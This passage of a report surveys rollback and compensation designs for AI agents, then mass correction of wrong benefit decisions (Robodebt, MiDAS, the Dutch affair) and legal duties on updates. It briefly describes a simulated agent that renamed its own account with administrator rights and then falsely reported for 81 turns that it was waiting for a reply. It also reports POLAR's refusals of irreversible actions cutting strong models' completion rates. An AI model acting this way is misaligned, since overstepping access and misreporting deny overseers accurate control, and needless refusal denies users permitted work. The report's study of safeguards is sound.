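SagaLLM has a language model plan the task, write a compensating action for each step and decide what to log. A separate agent checks the results. The log includes each step's inputs and outputs, the model's reasoning, and the dependencies between steps. After a failure, the system uses these dependencies to find the smallest set of steps it has to compensate for. Having the model write the compensating actions saves programming, but if it is wrong about how a booking tool works, for example, it may also write the wrong cancellation.

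RAC takes the running of the recovery away from the agent. A small program sits between the agent and its tools:

1. It logs each tool call as "pending" before the tool runs, and adds the result afterwards.
2. If the call fails for a reason that looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the job.
4. If that fails too, it compensates for the completed calls in reverse order.
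5. It tells the agent what happened, so that the agent can decide what to do next.

The developer can name the compensating tool in the agent's settings. The toolmaker can also name it in the tool's description, for example by marking "cancel flight" as the counterpart of "book flight", so that every agent using the tool can find it. If neither has done so, RAC uses a language model to choose one. RAC also has to find the right inputs, such as the confirmation number that the booking returned, which is required to cancel the flight.

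When RAC finds no compensating tool, it assumes that the original tool had no side effects. This is the riskiest part of RAC. An email tool usually has no "unsend" counterpart, so RAC could treat a sent email as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption that may need more work.

STRATUS makes the opposite choice and refuses any action that has no undo. Before each attempted repair it records the state of the system, and after at most 20 commands it compares the severity of the problem before and after:

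severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service guarantees, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the w's are weights. If the severity is the same or lower after the repair, the repair stays. Otherwise an undo agent reverses the commands from last to first. In one of the paper's examples, the severity starts at 15, rises to 22 during an upgrade and ends at 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software package raises the severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns it to 15.

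Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. They acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, especially when a change affects external systems. The severity formula counts only what engineers monitor, so if a repair silently deleted customers' records and cleared an alert, the severity would fall and STRATUS would keep the repair.

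POLAR, which Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, designed for smaller models, relies on a human expert. The expert describes in advance how each tool's effects can be undone and what is lost in the process. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and gives each step a score. A step that only partly compensates scores

w × (1 − loss)

where w is the expert's confidence that the step works. If the expert is certain (w = 1) and rates a cancellation fee as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.9. An irreversible step scores 0, and the whole sequence gets the score of its worst step. POLAR blocks anything below 0.8, so a fee that the expert rated at 0.3 would be enough to stop the booking. The software can show why it refused, although the expert's descriptions may be wrong.

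### Holding effects back until the task is finished

Cordon tries to avoid compensation by delaying the effects. It treats a whole task as one unit with three phases:

1. *Prepare.* The agent works on a shadow copy of the files. Messages, payments and other outside actions go into a queue called an outbox.
2. *Validate.* The software checks all the changes and queued actions together, including where the information in them came from.
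3. *Commit or abort.* If the task passes, the software applies the file changes and releases the queued actions. If not, it throws away the shadow copy and cancels the queue.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a password-like key, writes a summary, and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both normal, but the summary may carry the key into the message. Cordon tracks which results each new text draws on, so it can hold the message even if the key no longer appears in its original form.

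Staging can't cover every step of the heater order. The agent can hold back the email to the customer, but it can't find out whether the courier will accept the parcel without asking the courier. A step can't wait until the end if its result determines the next step. For those steps, an agent still needs compensating actions or a provisional version of the step, such as a hold on a card.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, use shorter units. Their agent analyses data in cycles: it explores the data, runs some code and validates the result. Only validated changes reach the shared workspace, and failed attempts don't enter the agent's memory. One of the checks uses the model's confidence, calculated as

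exp[(1/n) Σ log pᵢ]

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i of n. The software calculates this for an important piece of code with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence barely changes the confidence, the code may not be based on it, and the agent looks again. This suits data analysis, where a failed attempt mostly leaves files that the software can discard. A mistaken payment is a different matter, and for outside effects of that kind the paper also falls back on compensation.

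The six designs compare as follows:

| System | Who provides the undo | What it logs | When outside effects happen | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | Inputs, outputs, reasoning, dependencies | At each step | Journal article |
| STRATUS | The designers; actions without an undo are off limits | Each change and the state before it | At each step | Conference paper |
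| RAC | Developer, toolmaker or language model | Every tool call and its result | At each step | Conference paper |
| Cordon | The runtime discards local changes; released effects may need compensation | Results, their origins, queued effects, approvals | After the whole task passes | Preprint |
| Agentic Transaction | The runtime discards failed attempts and compensates where it can | Validated changes and the evidence for them | After validation | Preprint |
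| POLAR | A human expert | Reasons for each refusal | At each step, if an undo exists | Preprint |

### How the systems performed in tests

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems. They report that language models working alone often broke constraints or failed to recover from disruptions, and that SagaLLM did significantly better. The RAC study directly compares the two systems, mostly using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

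The first set of tests, τ²-bench, simulates customer service. A plain agent succeeded on 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. RAC scored 97%, 100% and 99%, and SagaLLM scored 97%, 98% and 100%. But an agent could also succeed by changing nothing and passing the customer to a human. In telecom, SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC fully completed 99%. RAC used more tokens there, 176,000 per task compared with 100,000.

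Perera and colleagues then wrote three problems with failures that the task description didn't mention. In the hardest, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two. Each system had three attempts at each problem:

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A machine breaks down briefly | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
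| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The third flight booking fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All four systems, including RAC, also failed the flight problem in all three attempts with GPT-5.4, a more powerful model. Three attempts are too few to say that the stronger model was worse, but the systems failed even though cancelling two bookings is about as simple as a saga can be.

SagaLLM also showed that unnecessary compensation can itself be a problem. It makes a plan before it starts, so it has to plan again after an unexpected failure. When its limits on tokens and planning rounds were removed for the permanent breakdown, it performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but with a real airline each one could be a cancellation with a fee.

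The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SagaLLM. Its published code failed when the RAC team ran it, and the team repaired it themselves after SagaLLM's authors didn't reply to their questions. The RAC team also designed the three new problems, which test the kind of recovery that RAC was built for.

STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many cloud repair problems as the best earlier agents on two sets of tests, AIOpsLab and ITBench, whether it used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Llama 3. Chen and colleagues attribute much of its success on complex problems to being able to undo a failed repair and try another, so undo helped the agents finish their work as well as limit the damage.

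Cordon's main test used 45 workflows, each designed to end in a harmful action. A plain agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45, but its designers built the workflows around the types of risk that its rules cover, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar risks. In a separate test of five failed tasks, the agent could resume correctly after all 15 rollbacks, and the median rollback took 4 milliseconds. Tasks finished about a quarter faster with Cordon, not counting the time people spent approving actions.

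Sun and colleagues report that Agentic Transaction outperformed leading agents, including Claude Code, by 10.6% on data analysis benchmarks, in experiments they describe as preliminary.

The POLAR results are the most useful for an operator who is considering blocking every irreversible action. Kang and colleagues tested six models on the three τ²-bench domains, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and domain. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations. On a scale from 0 to 1, four of the weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks.

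These scores measure whether the agent completed its task, not how much harm POLAR prevented, as the paper states. The losses make sense because customers often want something that can't be undone, and a weak agent's action is more likely to be one that nobody wanted. Asking the customer to confirm would be a natural compromise, and POLAR includes that option, but the paper has no verified comparison of how well it works.

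### A restored agent may pay twice

Many systems regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent's memory, so that the agent can continue after a crash. Suppose the claims agency's agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, pays a claimant 400 at 10:02, and crashes at 10:03. The software restores the 10:00 checkpoint, which has no record of the payment, so the agent pays the claimant again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that restored agents can repeat payments in this way under current frameworks.

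Payment software normally prevents this with an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the bank doesn't pay again. But a restored agent writes its request again from scratch, perhaps with a different reference or date. If the software calculates the key from the request's contents, the second key won't match the first, and the bank will treat the request as a new payment. The agency could avoid this by calculating the key from details that identify the debt, such as the claimant's number and the month she is owed for.

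The agency also has to keep its list of released payments outside the checkpoint. Otherwise the restore erases the record that would have prevented the second payment. Even with a good list, a crash can happen after the agent sends a payment but before the bank replies. In that case, Cordon resends the action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't go through, and marks it for review if it doesn't. The claimant may then be waiting for a payment that never went through, so someone should check with the bank quickly.

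Restoring the agent's memory also leaves outside changes in place, including ones that nobody expected. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a coworker in a simulated company, where some files were. Logged in as an administrator, the agent changed its own account name to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

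They also examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A language model labelled the runs and rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of them, so these numbers are rough. The errors typically began about a fifth of the way through the run, leaving many later steps that could build on them.

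Few researchers have worked on undoing agents' actions. In their survey of agents that keep information between tasks, Ding and colleagues found that 27 of 435 works, or about 6%, exposed any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 cover three different abilities: reverting something in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, which Ding and colleagues consider the rarest. Benchmarks give researchers little reason to work on undoing such effects, because even those that let agents change things, such as AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

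## Correcting wrong decisions about many people

Suppose model B decided every claim for 40 days before the agency put model A back. The rollback left B's 400,000 decisions in place, and some of them are wrong. To correct them, the agency has to stop enforcing suspect decisions, define the affected group, decide the cases again, repay what people lost, address the knock-on effects, notify people and check its own corrections.

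Much of the evidence on how this works at scale comes from three benefit systems that wrongly demanded money from people.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, applied a written formula and had no learned model. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement, explains the method. The software took a person's income from the tax office, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone who didn't explain a difference received a debt. The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

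MiDAS, the rule-based system that Michigan used to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, made a similar mistake. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that it averaged a claimant's earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for four weeks and has no work for the other nine. Her average over the 13 weeks is $200 a week. When she truthfully reports earning nothing in the nine weeks without work, the software finds a discrepancy in each.

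MiDAS accused over 40,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015. An audit of about 22,000 cases found that 93% of the accusations it checked were wrong. Gilman attributes the audit to the unemployment agency in one place and to the state's Auditor General in another. The agency's larger 2017 review, described earlier, reversed 85% of the findings.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used an algorithm that rated people with low incomes and people from ethnic minorities as more likely to commit fraud. According to Gilman, the authority accused as many as 30,000 parents, who had to prove their innocence without knowing what evidence was missing. The algorithm can't have been the only cause, because the compensation scheme also covers demands from before 2013.

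Australia and Michigan had early warnings. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and Beach finds that it was certainly clear by 2017 that the practice had no legal basis. Gilman argues that the cases reaching administrative judges in Michigan were enough to alert the agency by 2014. The Dutch inquiry reported in December 2020 and described an "unparalleled wrong".

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch affair |
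|---|---|---|---|
| System | Written formula | Written rules | Fraud-risk algorithm, plus older practices |
| Fault | Treated averaged income as proof of a debt | Treated averaged earnings and faulty data as proof of fraud | Targeted minorities and poor families, and made parents prove their innocence |
| Years until the fault was clear | About 2 | About 1 | About 7 |
| Method of correction | Refunds and cancelled debts, then a settlement that a larger one replaced | Agency review, refunds and settlements | Applications, individual assessments and standard amounts |
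| Main sums | A$112 million, then A$475 million, on top of refunds | US$20.8 million in refunds and a US$20 million settlement | At least €30,000 for each of over 43,000 parents |
| Uncorrected in 2026 | Most settlement payments; people who did not register | Individual cases and disputes over later conduct | Thousands of claims for further losses |

### Stopping collection, and the legal status of a wrong decision

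Collection should stop first because the harm grows while it continues. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the Dutch opinion site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes a mother whose wages the authorities began to seize in 2017. She kept €1,359 of about €3,718 a month before tax, and the seizure ended only in 2022.

The claims agency can suspend deductions, penalties and debt collection for everyone B decided against before it knows which decisions were wrong. If a debt turns out to be valid, the agency can usually collect it later.

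Lawyers then need to work out whether the decisions are legally valid. In many legal systems, a decision that an agency had no power to make is treated as never having been valid. If such a decision imposed a debt, the person never owed it, and the agency should return any money paid without waiting for an appeal. If the agency had the power to decide but got the facts wrong, the decision usually stands until the agency, a tribunal or a court sets it aside. The person then has to appeal in time, unless the agency reopens the case itself.

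Robodebt is an example of decisions without a valid basis. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that in 2021 the government consented to court declarations that some of its decisions were not validly made, and agreed not to collect certain invalid debts. But until a court or the government acts, an invalid decision can do as much damage as a valid one. The government kept collecting for years despite tribunal rulings and legal advice that income averaging alone could not establish a debt.

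Relying on appeals to correct Michigan's wrong fraud findings would have protected almost nobody. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the vast majority learned of the finding only after the deadline, so it stood by default even if it was plainly wrong.

If B refused people only because they had moved house, and no law allows that, the claims agency may be able to treat all those refusals as invalid and reverse them together. If B misread payslips, each refusal probably stands until someone sets it aside, although the agency can do so without an appeal.

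### Defining the affected group

The agency can find all 400,000 decisions by B's version identifier. It then replays them through A, the restored model. The two models disagree on 16,000 claims, and staff who examine those claims find the following:

| | B was right | B was wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **B refused, A would pay** | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| **B paid, A would refuse** | 7,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
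| **Total** | 10,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |

If the agency replaced all of B's answers with A's, it would correct 6,000 decisions and make 10,000 correct ones wrong. Going back to an older model can be a sensible way to stop a fault, but the older model's answers aren't a reliable list of corrections.

The replay also misses the 10,000 claims that both models got wrong. Together with the 6,000 above, these bring B's errors to 16,000, which matches the number of disagreements only by coincidence. Automatic replacement would raise the total to 20,000, while perfect review of every disagreement would cut it to 10,000.

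The shared errors make up about 2.6% of the 384,000 claims on which the models agree. If staff re-examined 1,000 of these claims at random, they would expect to find about 26 errors. From that sample, the agency could estimate that between about 6,000 and 14,000 people are affected, but it would still have to find them. It could search for groups with high error rates, check claims with scores close to the threshold and follow up complaints.

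Some people harmed by wrong decisions don't appear in the decision records. The 2026 Robodebt settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to both the death and the illness. They had no claim under the original case, so Beach had to add them.

On 25 November 2026, a Dutch court held the state liable for harm to the children of one accused parent. Each child had already received a fixed payment of €6,000 or €8,000. Three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). De Dagelijkse Standaard reports that the ruling doesn't automatically extend to other children, because the court considered the case exceptional.

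### Deciding again, and whether reviewers catch errors

A new decision has to rest on the evidence and the law that applied at the time, because removing a faulty method doesn't settle what the person was entitled to. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a category for people whose Robodebt the government later recalculated with better evidence. For some of them, the new debt was at least as large as the amount already collected.

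If officials review the files and decide the cases again, they probably won't find all the errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies shift blame onto junior staff.

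Green studies human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces its output. Staff who review a decision later know that something went wrong and may have more time, but it isn't clear how much better they do. More recent evidence from real systems is also mixed. In Waymo's school-bus incident of January 2026, for example, the remote worker gave the car the wrong answer.

Judges in Michigan did much better. One wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Australian tribunals also recognized the flaws in income averaging. The judges and tribunals were independent of the agencies, and they asked for evidence instead of starting from the computer's answer. But they heard only the cases of people who managed to appeal, and their rulings did not stop either system.

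Even a fairly good reviewer can do harm when most decisions are right. Suppose officials spot 70% of wrong decisions and mistakenly overturn 5% of correct ones:

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | New errors | B's errors afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16,000 disagreements | 4,200 | 500 | 12,300 |
| All 400,000 decisions | 11,200 | 19,200 | 24,000 |

Reviewing every decision would leave more wrong decisions than before, because it would wrongly overturn 5% of the 384,000 correct ones. That is 19,200 new errors, more than B made in total. The agency should therefore focus its review on groups where errors are common and require a second opinion before it overturns a decision in someone's favour.

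The agency should also measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Staff could decide each case without seeing B's answer, and the agency could mix in 200 cases that it knows were decided wrongly and for which it has the correct answers. If staff catch only 140 of those errors, they are missing about 30%. This follows Green's proposal that agencies should have to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and submit that evidence to public review.

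### Appeals, invitations, reviews and bulk payments

The agency must also choose how people enter the correction process. Suppose B refused 60,000 of the 400,000 claims and 8,000 of those refusals were wrong. A would also have refused half of these 8,000 claims. The average payment is 400, and staff can review 400 claims a day at a cost of 50 each. An appeal costs 300, and a fifth of the people wrongly refused appeal.

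Robodebt gives a rough response rate for invitations to claim. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, or 28% of the estimated 450,000 affected. The share who missed out unfairly is smaller than the remaining 72%, because some of those people weren't eligible or may have been content with an earlier refund.

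| Method | Time | Wrong refusals corrected | Cost beyond money owed | Who is left out |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Individual appeals | About 60 days each | 1,600 | 480,000 | 6,400 people who don't appeal |
| Invitations to all 60,000 | 42 working days after people reply | 2,240 | 840,000 | 5,760 people who don't reply |
| Review of the 7,000 refusals A would have paid | 18 working days | 4,000 | 350,000 | 4,000 people both models refused |
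| Review of all 60,000 refusals | 150 working days | 8,000 | 3 million | Nobody, if reviewers make no mistakes |
| Automatic payment to the 7,000 | One day | 4,000 | 1.2 million in wrong payments | 4,000 people both models refused |

Automatic payment costs 850,000 more than reviewing the same 7,000 claims, but it pays people up to 17 working days sooner. That could be worth it for people who can't pay their rent. For everyone else, the agency could review the 7,000 claims first and then the other 53,000 refusals, starting with the scores closest to the threshold. Appeals have to stay open either way, because no search will find every error.

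Inviting people to apply for a correction seems to take little work, but it shifts the work onto the people the agency harmed. Those who have moved, fallen ill or stopped trusting the agency are probably among the least likely to reply. Where the agency already has a person's bank account number and enough evidence to correct the decision, asking them to apply for their own money adds nothing.

The same choice arises when the agency compensates people for further losses. Robodebt claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The court notice proposed fixed payments of A$350 to A$1,750, depending on the person's category. An individual assessment can award up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience that followed a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for personal injury. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to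 March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first payments from individual assessments. Running the scheme may cost up to A$60 million, about an eighth of the compensation it distributes.

The Dutch experience shows that individual assessment can scale badly. In March 2026, about 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to calculate their actual losses. According to the Dutch government update *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), clearing the queue would have taken another 15 years. The government asked these parents to choose instead between two routes that pay standard amounts. They can still request an individual calculation afterwards, but it may give them less.

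People want more than speed, though. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* compares the two standard routes. A digital form can produce an offer within a month, while a foundation that first listens to each parent's story takes about three months. Four out of five parents choose the foundation. It was closing about 300 cases a month but needed to close 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, so the parents' preference is part of the reason for the delay.

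### Repaying people and repairing knock-on effects

Returning the money is usually the simplest part of correcting wrong decisions. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026) reports that all the Dutch parents recognised as victims have been repaid the childcare benefit that was wrongly collected from them. They also receive compensation for other harm. The average payment is over €40,000, or roughly €1.7 billion for 43,000 parents, before any claims for further losses. About 19,000 parents had made such claims by March 2026, and 3,300 had received compensation for them.

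Other organisations may have the original decision in their files. Michigan's fraud findings appeared in background checks, and some claimants faced criminal charges. The state dropped charges against 186 people. In the Dutch mother's case, the authorities also deducted the alleged debts from her housing and healthcare benefits, so reversing one decision meant recalculating several others.

The agency therefore needs to trace which organisations received or used each decision. If it passed a debt to a collector, the collector has to stop collecting, return its fees and correct anything it told a credit bureau. If another agency used the refusal as evidence, that agency has to decide its own case again. The agency can trace these effects through the effects field in the decision record only if the field names the organisations that received the information. Someone should also confirm that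 each organisation acted on the correction.

Compensation paid as a lump sum might count as income and reduce someone's benefits. Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* describes planned Australian legislation to protect settlement payments from tax, income tests and recovery schemes. Recipients still have to report changes in their bank balances and other assets.

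Settlements may also need correcting. The Australian court approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021, before a public inquiry obtained evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In June 2026 the court set that approval aside and approved a further A$475 million. In Michigan, a US$55 million settlement for people who had to repay money before their appeals finished was still awaiting final approval in April 2025. Claimants were also suing, alleging that the agency still froze benefits improperly.

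### Errors in people's favour

Half of B's errors in this example are wrong payments. The agency might want the money back, and some of the people it rightly refused could reasonably ask why others kept money they weren't entitled to. But recipients may have spent the money in good faith on food or rent, and the mistake was the agency's. Some rules let an agency reclaim any overpayment, and others only if the person caused the error or should have noticed it.

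The agency shouldn't demand repayment from the 9,000 people whom B paid and A would have refused, because B was right about 7,000 of them. An automatic demand would repeat Robodebt's basic mistake of treating a disagreement between two calculations as proof of a debt.

Reviewing the 9,000 first would cost 450,000 and find 2,000 wrong payments worth 800,000. If the agency recovered only half of that money, it would lose 50,000 before collection costs. It may do better to correct future payments, give people notice so they can adjust, and pursue past overpayments only where there is evidence of deception.

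A correction programme can also overpay. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* summarises reporting by the Dutch newspaper NRC about a family that received over €690,000. Officials had assumed that the tax authority had stopped the mother's benefit without warning. When two of her children sued for more, the ministry produced an internal register of letters in which the authority had repeatedly asked her for proof. The court concluded that, based on what is now known, the authority had not treated her with bias. The children's lawyer disputes the reasoning and expects to appeal.

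According to NRC, thousands of other parents may have received compensation on the same mistaken assumption. Demanding full proof from everyone would have delayed payment to the many real victims, but checking the register against a few hundred files at the start might have revealed the problem without that delay.

The Australian government has agreed not to reclaim money it paid under the 2021 settlement. A promise like this means the government can't recover any payments it made in error, but it lets people who have already received a false demand spend their compensation without fearing another.

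### Notifying people and checking the corrections

MiDAS posted its questions to claimants' online accounts, many of which were dormant, and gave them ten days to respond. The agency did not alert people to the questions by letter, email or phone. A correction sent the same way would have missed many of the same people. For the new Robodebt settlement, Services Australia used post, email, text messages and online inboxes, according to each person's preference.

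People who have left the country are easy to overlook. A Dutch bill of October 2026 would give parents abroad who were affected by the childcare benefits scandal the same terms and deadlines for support as those in the Netherlands (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

A useful letter from the claims agency would state what went wrong, the new decision, the refund amount and how staff calculated it. It would also explain how to object, and that people can accept the refund without giving up any further claim. If the agency can pay without a reply, it should say so in the letter, because people who have received one false demand may suspect another.

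Different staff should then check a random sample of corrected cases. If they examine 300 and find no mistakes, the agency can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the corrections are wrong. They should also sample cases the agency left unchanged, because they won't find people it missed by checking only corrections. Objections are another source of evidence. In February 2026, about 7,400 Dutch parents were contesting their assessments, roughly one for every six recognised victims.

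Finally, the agency has to copy the corrected outcomes into its training data and test cases, so that the next model doesn't learn to repeat B's mistakes.

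## Legal duties when automated decisions are changed, explained or reversed

Most organisations can choose whether to adopt the practices described so far, but the law requires some of them, depending on what a system decides, how it works and where it operates. Rules already govern updates to medical devices and cars. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 introduces similar rules for other systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The Act would cover the claims agency's model if the agency were in the EU.

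MiDAS and Robodebt probably would not count as AI systems under the EU AI Act. Recital 12 of the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, although such software has caused some of the largest failures in automated decision-making. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has no such exclusion.

The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet because a 2026 amendment, known as the Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the Act's own list of high-risk uses, such as benefits and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

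### Approving a change in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that needs regular retraining, that could mean a new application each time. A 2022 law therefore allows a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should have three parts:

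- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes and how the device should perform after them.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, and sets the pass marks in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

A change that is in the plan needs no new submission if the maker follows the protocol. The maker documents the change and updates the information for users. A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make.

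The FDA regards failed retraining, or a new model that misses a pass mark, as a deviation from the plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal. The guidance is based on binding law but isn't binding itself.

Many devices reach the American market because their makers show they are equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the maker of the new one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. Otherwise, a series of small updates could lower the standard for everyone else's devices.

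The current version of FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI devices were not using such plans.

### Substantial modification in the EU

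The AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a high-risk system goes into service, to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

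Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in service, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. It is less clear whether a model that engineers retrain monthly "continues to learn" in this sense, but the general definition may exempt its planned changes anyway.

The main difference from the American rule is that Article 43(2) lets providers of most systems on the Act's list, including those for benefits, assess themselves. The claims agency could therefore write its own plan, declare that an update falls within it and release the update without outside approval, though a regulator could still investigate later.

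An agency that buys its model may still have these duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. Fine-tuning a supplier's model could make the agency the provider.

### One update under both rules

The FDA doesn't regulate benefit decisions, but we can apply its rule to the agency's model for comparison. Suppose that before releasing model A, the agency wrote a plan that allows retraining on corrected records, with the same inputs and for the same purpose. Each new model must be at least 95% accurate, with a negative flip rate of no more than 2% overall and 4% in any group the agency has named.

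Model B is 96% accurate and has a negative flip rate of 1.5%. But in the earlier example of uneven errors, that rate was 9% among recent movers with irregular pay, so B fails if the plan names that group.

| Change | FDA rule | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| B meets every limit in the plan | No new submission | No new assessment |
| B exceeds the limit for recent movers | Probably a new submission | A new self-assessment if the change affects compliance |
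| B also starts deciding housing support, which the plan doesn't mention | Probably a new submission | A new self-assessment, because the purpose has changed |
| The agency goes back to A | Usually no new submission | No separate rule, but the agency has already assessed A |

In the second row, the agency can't raise the limit from 4% to 10% on its own under the FDA rule, because changing the plan also needs authorisation. Under the EU rule, missing the limit takes B outside the plan, but the agency could still argue that B meets the Act's accuracy requirements because it makes fewer errors overall.

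If the plan had not named recent movers, B would pass under both rules and the same people would lose their payments, because advance approval can catch only the problems that the specified tests check for.

The last row relies on another FDA guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017). Under that guidance, a change made only to return a device to its most recently cleared specification generally needs no new submission. This makes rollback legally easier than most repairs, provided the old version is still safe.

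### Approving the update process for cars

Under UN Regulation 156, an authority first certifies a vehicle manufacturer's system for managing updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify which vehicles an update is for, check that it is compatible with their current configuration, and determine whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. It can release other updates without separate approval. The EU has applied the regulation to all new vehicles since July 2024.

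Software relevant to a vehicle's approval can carry an identification number, which inspectors must be able to read from the vehicle. A similar check on Knight Capital's servers could have revealed that one of the eight still had the old code.

The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to roll back to the previous version or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted. This covers only failed installations, so it doesn't apply to an update that installs correctly but then makes the car drive past a school bus.

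Waymo's updates in the United States don't come under this regulation. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and regulators intervene through recalls.

### Keeping logs, stopping the system and correcting it

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

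Keeping logs for six months is not enough when faults take years to surface, as they did in Michigan. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be detailed enough to replay a decision. Article 18 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might find out how a system had changed but not why it refused a particular person.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires designers to make sure a person can override or reverse a system's output and stop the system safely. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision. If an organisation has reason to think a system it uses presents a risk, Article 26 requires it to suspend its use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

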